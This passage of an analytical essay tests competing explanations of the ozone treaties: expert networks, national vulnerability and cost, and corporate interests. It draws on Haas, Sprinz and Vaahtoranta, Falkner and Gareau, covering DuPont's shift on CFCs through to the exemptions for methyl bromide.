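The offices with members of the network wanted the second cut, and most of the others did not. Haas considers this split better evidence than a comparison between countries, because the damage and cost were the same for every office. As in the Mediterranean, the country's position depended on which part of the government prevailed.

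But it is harder to credit the network with Reagan's decision. The archive's editors call those six days "something of a mystery". They point to the Secretary of State, George Shultz, who was not on Haas's list, and to a favourable cost-benefit analysis by White House economists. Reagan's advisers also knew that without a treaty the courts would probably force the EPA to cut CFCs in the United States alone. And the White House science office sided with the opponents, so it mattered which scientists were in government.

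At one briefing, an official on the opposing side suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and Benedick thinks the ridicule that followed helped his side. The press attributed the remark to the Interior Secretary, Donald Hodel, but Haas was assured that it came from someone in another department.

### How the network reached other governments

*Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann, 2002) describes how the Americans tried direct persuasion, using their embassies and sending scientists abroad to explain the case for controls. American environmental groups also argued for controls in Europe and Japan. In Britain they got so many television interviews and prompted so many parliamentary questions that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them.

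UNEP gave the scientists somewhere to meet. Before the negotiations began, experts from Western Europe, Japan, the Soviet Union, China and India came to one of its workshops on CFCs. In 1987 UNEP had modellers compare how different limits on CFCs would affect the ozone layer, so that negotiators had forecasts for the options they were considering.

In a 1987 memo published by the National Security Archive, State Department officials wrote that many nations had come to support a freeze and further cuts, mainly because of efforts by the department, the US Information Agency and Lee Thomas. The officials were judging their own work and may have overstated its effect, but the memo shows that they thought persuasion was working.

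Haas considers the community's indirect influence more important. By influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, the community changed the circumstances in which every other government and company decided. Bills before the US Senate in 1987 would have cut American CFCs unilaterally and restricted trade with countries that did not follow. When Senator John Chafee asked at a hearing whether the bills were helping the negotiations, Benedick said yes.

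On this route, the experts' knowledge influences one powerful state, and ordinary economic pressure from that state influences the others. A foreign minister who fears losing exports to the United States can accept a treaty without believing anything about chlorine. Haas rejected coercion as an explanation in the Mediterranean, but it may have been how the experts' influence spread in the ozone case. I think most readers would agree that this makes the account more realistic, but the account then explains less about the governments under pressure.

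The second cut is the clearest case where the network may have made the treaty stricter. Officials on Haas's list fought for it against the European Community, Japan, the Soviet Union and half of Reagan's cabinet. The network may also have brought the treaty about sooner, since governments acted before anyone had proof of damage. Article 6 gave experts a lasting role by requiring the parties to convene expert panels and review the controls in light of their findings.

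DuPont changed its position on CFCs after the treaty. In March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making them. About three weeks later, after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported, the company announced that it would stop. DuPont also had commercial reasons, but these can hardly have changed much in the three weeks in which the new evidence appeared.

### Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union

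British scientists had discovered the ozone hole, but the British government was still one of the most reluctant. Benedick says that in 1985 it stopped paying for the Antarctic research behind the discovery, for "obvious political motives", and that the American chemical industry's association covered the shortfall. The only person on Haas's list who worked in Britain was Farman, and he was at a research institute. But the environment department had its own chief scientist, Martin Holdgate, whom Haas interviewed. Because the government had scientific advice, Haas has to argue that it lacked advisers who both shared the network's aims and had enough power to pursue them.

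In July 1988 British ministers still wanted to rely on the Montreal Protocol and voluntary action by industry (Hansard, 1988). By March 1989 Britain was hosting an international conference on saving the ozone layer. Between those dates a British group of ozone scientists published its second report, which fits Haas's explanation based on a network of scientists. Imperial Chemical Industries, the main British producer, also came out in favour of a phase-out in 1988, which fits Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's explanation based on state interests equally well.

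In France, CFC producers had the kind of access that atmospheric scientists had in Washington. Benedick's delegation once came across an official European Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, the French manufacturer, and company executives often sat on European delegations. This supports Haas's general point that a government's position depends on who drafts it, but we cannot tell from it whether the French government would have wanted anything different if someone else had drafted its position.

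The Community's position also softened for a reason unrelated to science. Haas explains that a committee of the past, present and future chairs of the council of environment ministers first worked out the common position. Once Britain's turn on it ended, the committee could support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them in the full council.

There is little evidence that the network influenced Japan or the Soviet Union. Haas lists no members in either country and held no interviews there. Yet by April 1987 American officials thought that the Community, Japan and possibly the Soviet Union were accepting limits on more chemicals and cuts beyond a freeze, according to a paper in the National Security Archive. If the network did influence the Japanese and Soviet governments, it probably did so through UNEP's meetings or American pressure.

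### Cuts before the proof

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while an expedition was still in Antarctica looking for the cause of the ozone hole. The expedition's first results came about two weeks later, and the Ozone Trends Panel reported six months after the signing. Benedick recalls that, at the time of the negotiations, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. The available readings suggested that less UV-B was reaching the ground. Most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly because no model had predicted it.

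This is the main objection to explaining the treaty by scientific consensus. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. still raises it in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, where he rejects a history of the ozone case in which consensus motivated policy.

The objection is right about the ozone hole, but scientists did agree on something narrower. From 1984, about 150 of them from various countries worked for more than a year on a joint study of nearly 1,100 pages, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. It supported the view that continued growth in CFCs was dangerous. The degree of danger was less certain, because the forecasts depended heavily on future sales, which atmospheric chemistry could not predict. Haas cites one estimate in which emissions growth of 2.5 per cent a year caused health effects 90 per cent greater than growth of 1.2 per cent.

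Consensual knowledge also cannot explain the figure of 50 per cent, which lay between what the Americans had asked for and what the Europeans would accept. It explains the 1990 phase-out much better. By then scientists had measured the ozone loss, knew its cause, and could say that chlorine had to fall from three parts per billion to two before the Antarctic ozone could recover.

Grundmann doubts that the scientific reports drove policy, even when they were clear. He accepts that governments used them to justify controls, but thinks public concern mattered more, and that a network including campaigning scientists had stirred it up. In the weeks before Montreal, the *New York Times* alone ran eight articles on the subject, while the German press ran only two. This fits the difference between the United States and the Community as a whole, but it fits West Germany badly, because by May 1987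 it was already aiming to eliminate CFCs by 2000.

### Framing and assessment

Karen Litfin's *Ozone discourses* (1994) offers another explanation of how governments came to act on uncertain science. Its central figures are "knowledge brokers", who translate research for policymakers and choose how to present it. On her account, facts alone do not determine policy. Faced with an unexplained ozone hole and conflicting models, one official can reasonably decide to wait for better evidence, while another can point out that CFCs last for a century and that waiting may make the damage irreversible. The brokers succeeded when they persuaded governments to take the second view and consider the problem over generations instead of a few years.

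American law already favored precaution. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act had let the EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and thereby endanger health. Morris (2021) notes in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* that the lawyer Alan Miller wrote a petition that compelled the agency to draw up a plan long before the science was certain. So a scientist whose precautionary argument could succeed in Washington might fail with the same argument in London.

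Litfin and Haas disagree about where experts get their power. *Science backs the politically correct*, a 1995 review of Litfin's book on the India Environment Portal, reports her view that persuasiveness depends on the strength of competing descriptions of the problem, not on institutional position. That goes too far for the American case, where Thomas and Benedick could defend their description because they held the relevant posts. But Litfin can explain why the ozone hole changed the debate before anyone could explain the hole itself, which is difficult for Haas because he focuses on shared causal beliefs. The weakness of her account is that we tend to learn which description was powerful only by seeing which one won.

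Parson puts more weight on organised assessments than on individual scientists. In the early 1980s six bodies, including NASA, the European Community and the British government, commissioned separate reports on ozone. Watson told Grundmann that industry and others emphasised the differences between the reports, so he persuaded the international research community to write a single assessment. The underlying science was much the same, but opponents of controls could no longer quote one official report against another.

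In a 1993 chapter, Parson argues that assessment panels, which had a reputation for international objectivity, gave science a direct channel into the negotiations and made it harder to obstruct them with spurious scientific disagreements. This explains the treaty's timing, which a story about gifted individuals does not. Rowland and Molina had campaigned since 1974 and got no international limits for over ten years, but the treaty came a year after the joint assessment of 1986. However, the ozone hole and a change of attitude in American industry also became public in that period, so the dates alone cannot show that the assessment led to the treaty.

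Haas could fairly claim that part of this supports his account, because Watson was a member of the epistemic community and expert networks can organise assessments. But Parson's account leads to different practical advice, which is to fund a joint report before trying to place a scientist in a ministry.

### Does uncertainty help Haas too much?

Haas also has a reply to the objection about proof. He expects experts to gain influence when officials are uncertain, so his account predicts a treaty signed before there was proof.

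The reply is consistent with what Haas wrote, but it makes his account harder to refute, because governments could act before or after scientists agree without contradicting it. Haas can attribute later action to the persuasive effect of the experts' consensus and earlier action to the influence that uncertainty gave them.

The network explanation can still be tested by using it to predict which governments will move first. While the science is uncertain, states with members of the network in important posts should be ahead of the others. Once the evidence is plain, the gap should close, since governments no longer need scientists to interpret it for them. The United States and Britain roughly followed this pattern, with positions that were far apart in 1987 and close together by 1989.

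Benedick names Australia, Austria, Canada, Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland among the governments that chose to act while the science was still ambiguous. Canada, Sweden and Norway had restricted aerosols at about the same time as the United States. Haas's list includes no one who worked in any of these nine countries. They may have had local experts whom he did not name, and a study of their environment ministries could show whether they did. Until someone finds such experts, the posts held by members of the network do not explain why these governments supported action early.

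## The ozone treaties explained by vulnerability and cost

Finland, Norway and Sweden wanted strict rules on CFCs before most governments did, although Haas names no member of his network in any of the three countries. In the autumn of 1983, a year and a half before British scientists reported the ozone hole, they jointly proposed an annex to the planned ozone convention that would limit and reduce the use of CFCs. According to the cost-and-vulnerability account, they wanted strict rules because their mostly fair-skinned populations were at risk from stronger ultraviolet light and they had no producer the size of DuPont or ICI to protect.

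### The 1994 test and its two awkward cases

*The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* applies the model to the negotiations that led to the Montreal Protocol. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta measured vulnerability by skin cancer rates from the mid-1970s. They then compared each country's class with what its government had asked for, drawing on UNEP working group papers.

They based their measure of vulnerability on what officials could have known in the early 1980s. It became clear only after Montreal that ozone loss is worst near the poles, so Norway's latitude doesn't raise its vulnerability score. This is sensible in a study of why governments decided as they did, but it also means that the measure already depended on what scientists had told governments by then.

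Sprinz and Vaahtoranta judged that their predictions for ozone were "largely borne out", but acknowledged that two countries fitted badly. They had classed the United States as an intermediate, with high vulnerability and high cost, and West Germany as a dragger, with low vulnerability and high cost. Yet both countries supported large reductions by the end of the negotiations.

These wrong predictions matter more than a count of countries shows, because the count gives a correct prediction for Finland the same weight as a wrong one for the United States. Finland could not have brought about a treaty on its own. The United States led the campaign for the treaty and had the world's largest CFC producer, and West Germany later pushed the European Community towards a phase-out.

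Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that falling abatement costs made governments more willing to accept demanding ozone rules, and that the prospect of selling substitutes led some to favour stricter ones. They cite Benedick, who reports that the West German government announced a phase-out by 1995 after concluding that alternatives to the main chemicals were close to commercial use for nearly all purposes.

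That explains the German position of 1990 better than the one of 1987. More generally, a country with a large CFC industry has a lot to lose from a ban, but the same firms have the laboratories and customers they need to sell a replacement. The industry can therefore lead the country to resist a treaty or to demand one, and the model needs a rule for when the first effect gives way to the second. That rule can't be derived from its two ratings.

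### How the measurements affect the classes

If "high" means above average, a country's class depends on which other countries are in the sample. Suppose five countries have skin cancer rates of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The average is 6, so the last two count as highly vulnerable. If a sixth country with a rate of 30 joins the sample, the average rises to 10 and all five count as less vulnerable, even though their own rates haven't changed. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but researchers have to decide where to set it.

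Using averages also means that, unless all the countries are identical, some will always be above the average and some below it. The model can therefore be used to predict which governments should be keener than others, but it would class some as pushers and others as draggers even if every country had an overwhelming interest in a ban. So a good result in the ozone test supports the model's ranking of the states but is very little evidence of why there was a treaty at all.

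Skin cancer is a reasonable indicator of vulnerability for the early 1980s, but Sprinz and Vaahtoranta note that it has other causes, and they had too few countries to separate these causes statistically. They also had no mid-1970s figures for Austria or the Netherlands. The Netherlands would have been a useful test because it had put forward its own proposal to control CFC use in October 1984.

Skin cancer is also only one kind of damage. A UNEP summary reproduced by Iowa State University estimates that the treaty will have prevented about 20 million skin cancers, 120 million cataracts and $238 billion in crop damage worldwide between 1987 and 2060. These estimates came too late to influence the Montreal talks, but they show how much the choice of indicator matters. Cataracts and crop losses are not concentrated among fair-skinned people, so a test that used them could rate India as highly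 vulnerable, while one that used skin cancer probably would not.

Cost is harder to rate, because the rating could count either the cost of giving up CFCs altogether or the cost of the next cut. By the late 1970s, American firms had stopped using CFCs in most spray cans, but most European firms had not. When European firms did switch, the hydrocarbons they used turned out to be cheaper than the chemical industry's replacement, although converting the factories cost more. In 1987 the European Community therefore still had its cheapest cuts to make, while the United States had already made them. If positions depended on the cost of the next cut, the Community should have supported cuts more strongly than the United States did.

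The cost of a treaty also depends on what would happen without one. Reagan's advisers expected the courts to force cuts in the United States if there was no treaty. For American producers, the expected alternative was therefore controls that would apply to them but not to their European competitors, and a treaty looked much cheaper against that baseline than against one of no controls. I think this is the best defence of an interest-based explanation of the American position, but it requires a researcher to know a country's domestic law as well as its skin cancer rate and the cost of cutting its CFCs.

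### DuPont's changes of position

DuPont believed the science and also had another product to sell. Either could explain why it gave up a profitable product, so the order of events is important. The figures on its research come from Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

| Date | Science | DuPont's work on substitutes | DuPont's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | A disputed hypothesis | About $70 million over five years | Against controls |
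| 1986 | Ozone hole reported the year before; joint assessment published | Revives its research programme | Supports an international cap on the growth of emissions |
| Late 1987 | Cause of the hole established soon after the treaty | Producers begin to pool safety tests | Supports the treaty, but not a phase-out |
| March 1988 | Ozone Trends Panel reports on 15 March | Over $30 million for the year | Endorses a phase-out |
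| 1989 | UNEP's expert panels report | Over $45 million; promises a main substitute by the end of 1990 | Aims to finish by 2000 |

Both accounts can explain the change in 1986. New science and new research spending came that year, and many observers suspected that DuPont wanted regulation to create a market in which it would have a head start.

The science better explains why the company reversed itself in March 1988. It did so within weeks of refusing to stop production, and managers involved in the decision attributed it to the scientific evidence. The chemical HFC-134a, its most promising long-term replacement for use in refrigerators, was not ready, and the industry did not then expect to make it on a commercial scale before 1993.

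Falkner objects that the panel's report did not require any particular policy. DuPont could have replied that the Montreal limits were a sensible precaution and that nothing more was needed. Most industries that used CFCs had access to the same report and did say this. DuPont responded differently because it had a research programme it could turn into sales, while a maker of air conditioners had factories designed around CFCs. DuPont could also afford the risk, because CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of its revenue in 1987 and had below-average profit margins.

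The panel seems to have determined when a large producer changed position, and commercial circumstances determined that it was DuPont. Neither account fully explains this. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta can explain why DuPont was ready to change, but not why it did so that month. Haas can explain the timing, but he would need a further reason why the same findings did not sway most CFC users.

### What firms sold and what governments demanded

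Falkner focuses mainly on the period after 1987, for which the evidence that commercial interests mattered is stronger. He argues that the chemical companies had "technological power". Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so the companies' research decisions shaped what ministers thought they could demand.

Hoechst, the largest West German producer, is one of his examples. It endorsed an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95 per cent cut, and in April 1989 it set a deadline of 1995. The West German government then adopted a plan for a 95 per cent cut by 1995 and argued for the same deadline in the European Community. CFCs made up about 0.5 per cent of Hoechst's turnover, and the company was moving out of cheap bulk chemicals anyway.

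But in May 1987, nineteen months before Hoechst agreed to an eventual phase-out, West Germany was already aiming to eliminate CFCs. The company's decision can help explain why the deadline moved forward, but not why the government wanted a phase-out. The West German spray-can industry had accepted a schedule of cuts before Montreal, so some of the cost had fallen by then, but only in the sector where CFCs were easiest to replace.

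At the London meeting in 1990, the European Community wanted to end CFC use by 1997, while the United States and Japan preferred 2000, the date the parties adopted. Falkner attributes much of this difference to the producers, since Hoechst was ready for an earlier date and DuPont doubted that 1997 was possible. The year before, President Bush had committed the United States to a phase-out on the condition that safe substitutes were available.

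The clearest case is the dispute over CFC substitutes. DuPont and the French company Atochem expanded their production of HCFCs, which are related to CFCs and damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. ICI put more of its effort into HFCs, which contain no chlorine and so do not harm the ozone layer, although they warm the climate. In the early 1990s most European governments wanted to end certain HCFC uses early. The United States wanted more time, and at Copenhagen in 1992 it won permission to use HCFCs in air conditioners for large buildings until 2030. France, however, supported the United States.

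The Americans and most of the Europeans had thus nearly swapped their roles of the mid-1980s. Differences in knowledge do not easily explain this, because UNEP's panels gave every government the same assessments. American experts may have lost some influence after the change of administration in 1989, but that would not explain why France left the European majority. The American and French positions both fit what each country's largest producers had chosen to make.

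Cost could also weaken a policy after everyone had agreed on it. American car makers had 140 million vehicles on the road whose air conditioners needed CFCs, and DuPont was planning to stop production in 1994. The US government asked the company to continue for another year because it feared that drivers would blame it for higher repair bills. The request concerned domestic implementation, not a negotiating position, but it came from the country whose experts had done most for the treaty, at a time when hardly anyone in government disputed the science.

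### The Multilateral Fund, China and India

China and India still used much smaller amounts of CFCs than the rich countries, and both stayed out of the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They joined only after the London meeting agreed on the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial states help developing countries pay to switch to substitutes.

The rich countries had good reason to pay. Grundmann (1999), in *Transnationale Umweltpolitik zum Schutz der Ozonschicht*, points out that one country's emissions can damage the ozone layer but no country can protect it alone. A treaty therefore had to include every state that might produce CFCs in future, as well as the few that already did. If China and India had made more refrigerators, they could have undone much of the CFC reduction that the Americans and Europeans were paying for at home.

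We can write the choice facing a developing country as a short condition. It gains by joining if

F + T > C − B

where C is the cost of replacing CFCs, B is the damage to itself that it avoids by joining, F is the money it gets from the fund, and T is the trade it would lose by staying outside. Suppose that C is 100 and B is 30, so the country needs at least 70 from the other two. If the loss of trade is worth 15, it stays out. A payment of 60 brings the total to 75, and it joins. These figures are invented, but the terms correspond to real features of the treaty.

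The trade term came from the treaty's ban on members trading the controlled substances with non-members. Rooper (2024), in *An International Climate Success Story*, calls the ban the "stick" that accompanied the "carrots" of financial aid and technical help. The treaty also lowered C by letting developing countries wait. According to a table published by the UK Parliament, they had until 2010 to stop using CFCs, compared with 1996 for developed countries, so they could use substitutes that others had already tested and made cheaper. The fund also mattered because developing countries still had to pay for new factories. Sharon Beder quotes a Malaysian legal researcher, Saradha Thanarasjasingam, who wrote that the main obstacle to replacing CFCs "is cost, not chemistry".

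This fits the cost-and-vulnerability account well. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta suggest that a side payment works best when it is small relative to the donor's wealth and large relative to the recipient's. Chinese and Indian experts had attended a UNEP workshop on CFCs before the Montreal negotiations began, so both governments had some access to the science when they stayed out. The main change in London was the side payment they were offered.

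We cannot tell from the sequence how much money alone would have achieved. The stronger evidence of ozone loss after 1987 may also have raised B in Beijing and Delhi, and the United States and Europe had by then decided to stop making CFCs, which made the trade ban a greater threat. Still, it seems unlikely that science alone would have been enough, because poorer countries made help with the cost a central demand.

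In 1999 Grundmann cited critics who doubted whether the developing countries would act once their ten-year grace period ended. By 2009 every country had ratified the treaty, and Rooper puts the fall in ozone-depleting substances since 1990 at 98 per cent.

### Who supplied the figures?

Haas has a strong reply to the explanation based on vulnerability and cost. Governments could not observe ozone loss directly, and most of the damage lay in the future, so their estimates of vulnerability came from the scientists whose influence is in dispute. If those scientists changed the estimates and the new estimates changed policy, Haas can claim the result as support for his own explanation.

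American estimates of skin cancer show how the figures depended on them. *The chlorofluorocarbon problem*, an article in Resources, sets out the steps. Each 1 per cent loss of ozone lets through about 2 per cent more harmful ultraviolet light, and each 1 per cent more of that light causes about 2 per cent more skin cancer. The percentage increase in skin cancer is therefore about four times the percentage loss of ozone:

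increase in skin cancer ≈ 2 × 2 × loss of ozone

If each 1 per cent of ozone lost causes 4 per cent more cancer cases, a forecast loss of 11 to 16 per cent means 44 to 64 per cent more cases, or about 162,000 a year in the United States by the article's estimate, most of them not fatal. A forecast loss of 3 per cent means only 12 per cent more. An economist comparing a treaty's benefits with its costs had to take the forecast from atmospheric chemists and the link to cancer from medical researchers. The White House economists who produced the favourable 1987 study must have relied on both.

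The reply is right about the size of the damage but less convincing about the differences between countries. Suppose one country has 1,000 cases of skin cancer per million people and another has 250. If the forecast ozone loss is 16 per cent, the first expects 640 more cases per million and the second 160. If it is 3 per cent, they expect 120 and 30. The number of extra cases depends on the forecast, but the first country always expects four times as many as the second. That ratio comes from the existing number of cases, which doctors had recorded for reasons unrelated to CFCs.

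The real pattern was less tidy than this example, because ozone loss varies with latitude and the link to cancer varies with skin type. But the example shows the limits of Haas's argument. Scientists could persuade all governments that the problem was worse than they had thought, which helps explain why countries acted when they did and how far they were willing to go. It does not explain why Finland was ahead of Japan. To explain that, Haas would have to show that the experts had better access in Finland, and he has not.

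Sprinz and Vaahtoranta could also answer that it does not matter who produces the estimate. If a government would have responded the same way to a report from any competent laboratory, then the scientists supplied information and the country's interest determined its position. The dispute in Washington counts against this, because departments with access to the same forecasts disagreed about the second round of cuts.

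The estimates of cost have a similar problem, which has received less attention. In 1987 both producers and users of CFCs said that a complete phase-out was neither technically nor economically feasible. The electronics industry was especially certain that it needed CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and the US military, its largest customer, required the use of CFC solvents. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and the firm Petroferm announced a cleaner made from a natural product. Other manufacturers changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992.

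A government that asked industry about its abatement cost in 1987 would have rated that cost too high. Falkner shows that companies influenced what governments thought possible, and some of the companies' experts later sat on UNEP's technology panel. Governments therefore depended on experts to judge both their vulnerability and their costs. Haas's list includes nobody whose job was cleaning circuit boards, but an account of how experts change what governments want should probably include the engineers who told them what abatement would cost.

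### Which account fits which shift

Haas's explanation still fits the American campaign for a second round of cuts in 1987 better. The next cut probably cost more in the United States than in Europe. The threat that only American firms would face controls explains why the United States wanted a treaty, but not why it pressed for a second cut.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta better explain the early Nordic proposals, the entry of China and India, and the 1990s disputes over deadlines and HCFCs. In those disputes, governments had much the same science but different commercial interests, which is about as close to a controlled comparison as the ozone case offers.

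The two explanations account equally well for Britain's change of position in 1988 and 1989 and for DuPont's decision to support a cap in 1986. Telling the motives apart would require internal records from the British environment department and DuPont.

West Germany's position in 1987 is hard to explain by either state interests or an epistemic community. The country had a large CFC industry and, by Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's measure, low vulnerability. The only person on Haas's list who worked there was Paul Crutzen, and he was at a research institute. Skin cancer rates and Haas's list don't show who persuaded the government to aim for a phase-out before the country's largest producer was willing to accept one.

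## Methyl bromide: the same treaty with costlier substitutes

West Germany, Britain and the United States differed in much more than their experts and industries, so it is hard to say why they took different positions on CFCs. Comparing two chemicals under one treaty removes some of these differences. Methyl bromide, a pesticide, also depletes the ozone layer, and governments regulate it under the Montreal Protocol with advice from the same system of expert panels. The United States had led the campaign against CFCs, but from 2003 it fought to keep methyl bromide for its farmers, especially strawberry and tomato growers.

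### A fumigant for strawberry fields

Growers treat the soil with methyl bromide before planting to kill pests and fungi. In California the main danger to strawberries is Verticillium wilt, which even a little fungus in the soil can cause. Gareau (2008), in *Dangerous Holes in Global Environmental Governance*, explains that fumigation let growers plant strawberries densely on the same land for many seasons, with little need to rotate in less profitable crops. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, reports that the United States used about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, almost 40 per cent of the world total. About half of the US amount went to Florida tomatoes and California strawberries.

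Scientists rate such chemicals by ozone-depleting potential, the amount of ozone a tonne destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. They first put methyl bromide at 0.7 and lowered the figure to 0.4 in 1997. Methyl bromide does its damage quickly, so a ban would also help quickly. Under certain conditions, cutting emissions by a tenth could do as much good as bringing the CFC phase-out forward by three years. But Backstrom (2002) notes in *Methyl Bromide* that the ocean, plants and soil also emit the chemical. No such natural source complicated the case against CFCs.

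In 1992 the United States proposed that industrial countries stop using methyl bromide by 2000. Its Clean Air Act already required it to end the use of any substance with an ozone-depletion potential above 0.2. France and Israel, which had large producers, opposed restrictions, and the parties agreed only to a freeze. In 1997 they adopted a phase-out schedule under which industrial countries would cut their use by 25 per cent in 1999, 50 per cent in 2001 and 70 per cent in 2003, and end it in 2005. Developing countries had until 2015. Quarantine treatments, which stop pests from travelling with traded goods, were exempt.

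### Two kinds of exemption

The parties allowed exceptions to both bans, but on different terms. A CFC use was "essential" only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and had no feasible alternative. The country requesting the exception also had to minimise emissions and show that existing stocks were inadequate. Inhalers qualified, as did some laboratory work and a solvent for cleaning the space shuttle's rocket boosters.

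For methyl bromide, the 1997 meeting created a "critical use" exemption. A government had to find that losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption", and that the user had no technically and economically feasible alternative suited to the crop and the local circumstances. The EPA pointed out that the parties let the requesting government alone decide whether there would be such a disruption. A strawberry grower's losses could count under this exemption, although a refrigerator maker could not have kept its CFCs by showing that it would lose sales to a foreign rival.

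Gareau (2015), in *Lessons from the Montreal Protocol delay in phasing out methyl bromide*, argues that this wording put corporate profit ahead of precaution, and calls it the only such abuse in the treaty's history. The clause may also have been a concession made to secure the 2005 deadline. *Balancing Expertise* (2019), a chapter on the treaty's expert committees, reports that the United States in particular pushed for these exemptions at the meeting that set the date.

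Governments exempted similar tonnages of CFCs and methyl bromide, but the methyl bromide exemptions were a much larger share of earlier use. Governments exempted about 13,870 tonnes of CFCs for 1996, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions*. They exempted about 16,050 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005, which would destroy less ozone because each tonne does roughly half as much damage. The CFC exemptions equalled only about 5 per cent of the world's 1988 use of CFC-113 alone, while the methyl bromide exemptions equalled about a quarter of all methyl bromide used worldwide in 1991.

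### The exempted tonnages

The yearly totals come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

| Year | Tonnes exempted | Year | Tonnes exempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about 16,050 | 2015 | 745 |
| 2006 | about 13,410 | 2016 | 658 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 2017 | 290 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 2018 | 244 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 2019 | 29 (probably an error) |
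| 2010 | 3,572 | 2020 | 82.9 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2021 | 69.6 |
| 2012 | 1,261 | 2022 | 43.6 |
| 2013 | 611 | 2023 | 52.6 |
| 2014 | 484 | 2024 | 3.86 |

The total rose in 2015 because the developing countries' own deadline arrived and they could now apply as well.

For 2005, the United States received exemptions for almost 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide, about 60 per cent of the total. Gareau (2010) puts the share at "almost half", which is too low if the American and total tonnages are right. He puts the American share for 2009 at over 90 per cent, so other countries were giving up the chemical faster.

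In *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group that fought the exemptions, credits the Obama administration with the change. But the world total had already fallen by more than half between 2005 and 2008, and the American amount had been falling too. By the mid-2010s the United States had stopped asking for exemptions for crops, and its strawberry growers stopped using methyl bromide in 2016. The panel received one request for 2025, for 2.85 tonnes to treat a strawberry nursery in Canada.

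The totals record what governments asked for and got, so they are the right measure of governments' positions but a poor measure of how fast farmers changed their methods. The panel warns that growers could also draw on old stocks. In 2004 campaigners showed delegates pictures of almost 6,000 tonnes stored in the United States, some of it in railway tank cars.

### Gareau's explanation

Gareau, a sociologist who attended the treaty's meetings from 2003 to 2008, argues that the CFC phase-out succeeded because it offered economic opportunities. The largest CFC producers expected to sell the replacements and could absorb the cost of switching more easily than smaller rivals. The three smallest American producers had all sold out by 1989. But makers of methyl bromide had no substitute to sell, and their customers feared losing sales to competitors, especially growers in China, who used little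 of the chemical.

This is close to Prittwitz's point about third parties who profit from selling a remedy, but it is a narrower claim than the cost-and-vulnerability account needs. A phase-out can succeed without a new product to sell if it is cheap enough. The treaty also covers halons, which are used to extinguish fires. Industrial countries stopped producing them by 1993, before they stopped producing CFCs and before chemical alternatives were fully on the market. Users could manage because they had large stocks and could avoid needless discharges.

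Gareau also describes a dispute among the experts. The methyl bromide committee, which reports to the assessment panel, had 65 members in 1994, including producers of the chemical. Its co-chair, Jonathan Banks, observed that this industry made no alternatives and so had no business interest in them. In 1995 most members thought a 50 per cent cut was feasible by 2001. One minority thought users could give up the chemical completely by then, while another thought they could cut only a few per cent. Leaders of the assessment process told Parson that they were now meeting the obstruction they had expected, but never experienced, from CFC producers.

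By 1998 the committee had reported that alternatives existed for 95 per cent of uses. In 2003, according to Gareau, it recommended against the American request for almost 2,500 tonnes for strawberry fields. It could point to 232 projects in developing countries, which had found at least one effective alternative for every crop or situation tested except ginseng root rot and moist fresh dates. The American delegation replied that soils and climates differ, and that California limited how much of some alternative fumigants growers could use in each township.

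In Nairobi in November 2003, an American delegate warned that rejecting the exemptions could "shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported the treaty. At a special meeting in March 2004, the committee recommended most of them. One member objected and presented a table showing that farmers had grown melons, herbs and dates without methyl bromide.

*Balancing Expertise* describes the sequence differently. It says the committee declined in 2003 to rule on whether countries were right about the lack of alternatives, and governments then gave it revised guidance. In both accounts, the committee changed its recommendation after governments changed its instructions, so the new recommendation is weak evidence that its members had changed their minds about strawberries.

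### What the substitutes turned out to cost

Economists also disagreed. Those who assumed an abrupt end to methyl bromide predicted high costs for growers, while those who assumed a gradual withdrawal predicted low ones. The American request relied on a study by researchers at the University of California, Davis, with funding from the California Strawberry Commission, which represented the growers. Other economists concluded that growers would bear only a fraction of the costs the government had claimed.

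Mayfield and Norman (2012), in *Moving away from methyl bromide*, compared the predictions with what happened in California. Yields, acreage, exports and revenues all rose while growers used less of the chemical. Gareau (2017), in *Sociology in Global Environmental Governance*, takes this as proof that the low estimates were the accurate ones. They were accurate for a gradual withdrawal. But the withdrawal was gradual because of the exemptions, so California's experience doesn't show what a sudden ban in 2005 would have cost.

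The substitutes also posed health risks. One was chloropicrin, which armies have used as a war gas. Another, methyl iodide, worked well against soil pests but is a neurotoxin and a carcinogen, and it left the American market in 2012 after chemists campaigned against it. A state official worried about farm workers could therefore object to a substitute for reasons unrelated to strawberry profits.

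### Agreement on the damage and agreement on the substitutes

Both Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's account and the expert-network account predict the delay over methyl bromide. Protecting the same ozone layer cost more than it had with the other chemical, and the American government became less willing to pay. Taken alone, this contrast seems to favour Sprinz and Vaahtoranta. But expert agreement was also weaker for methyl bromide, and on the expert-network account divided experts have less influence.

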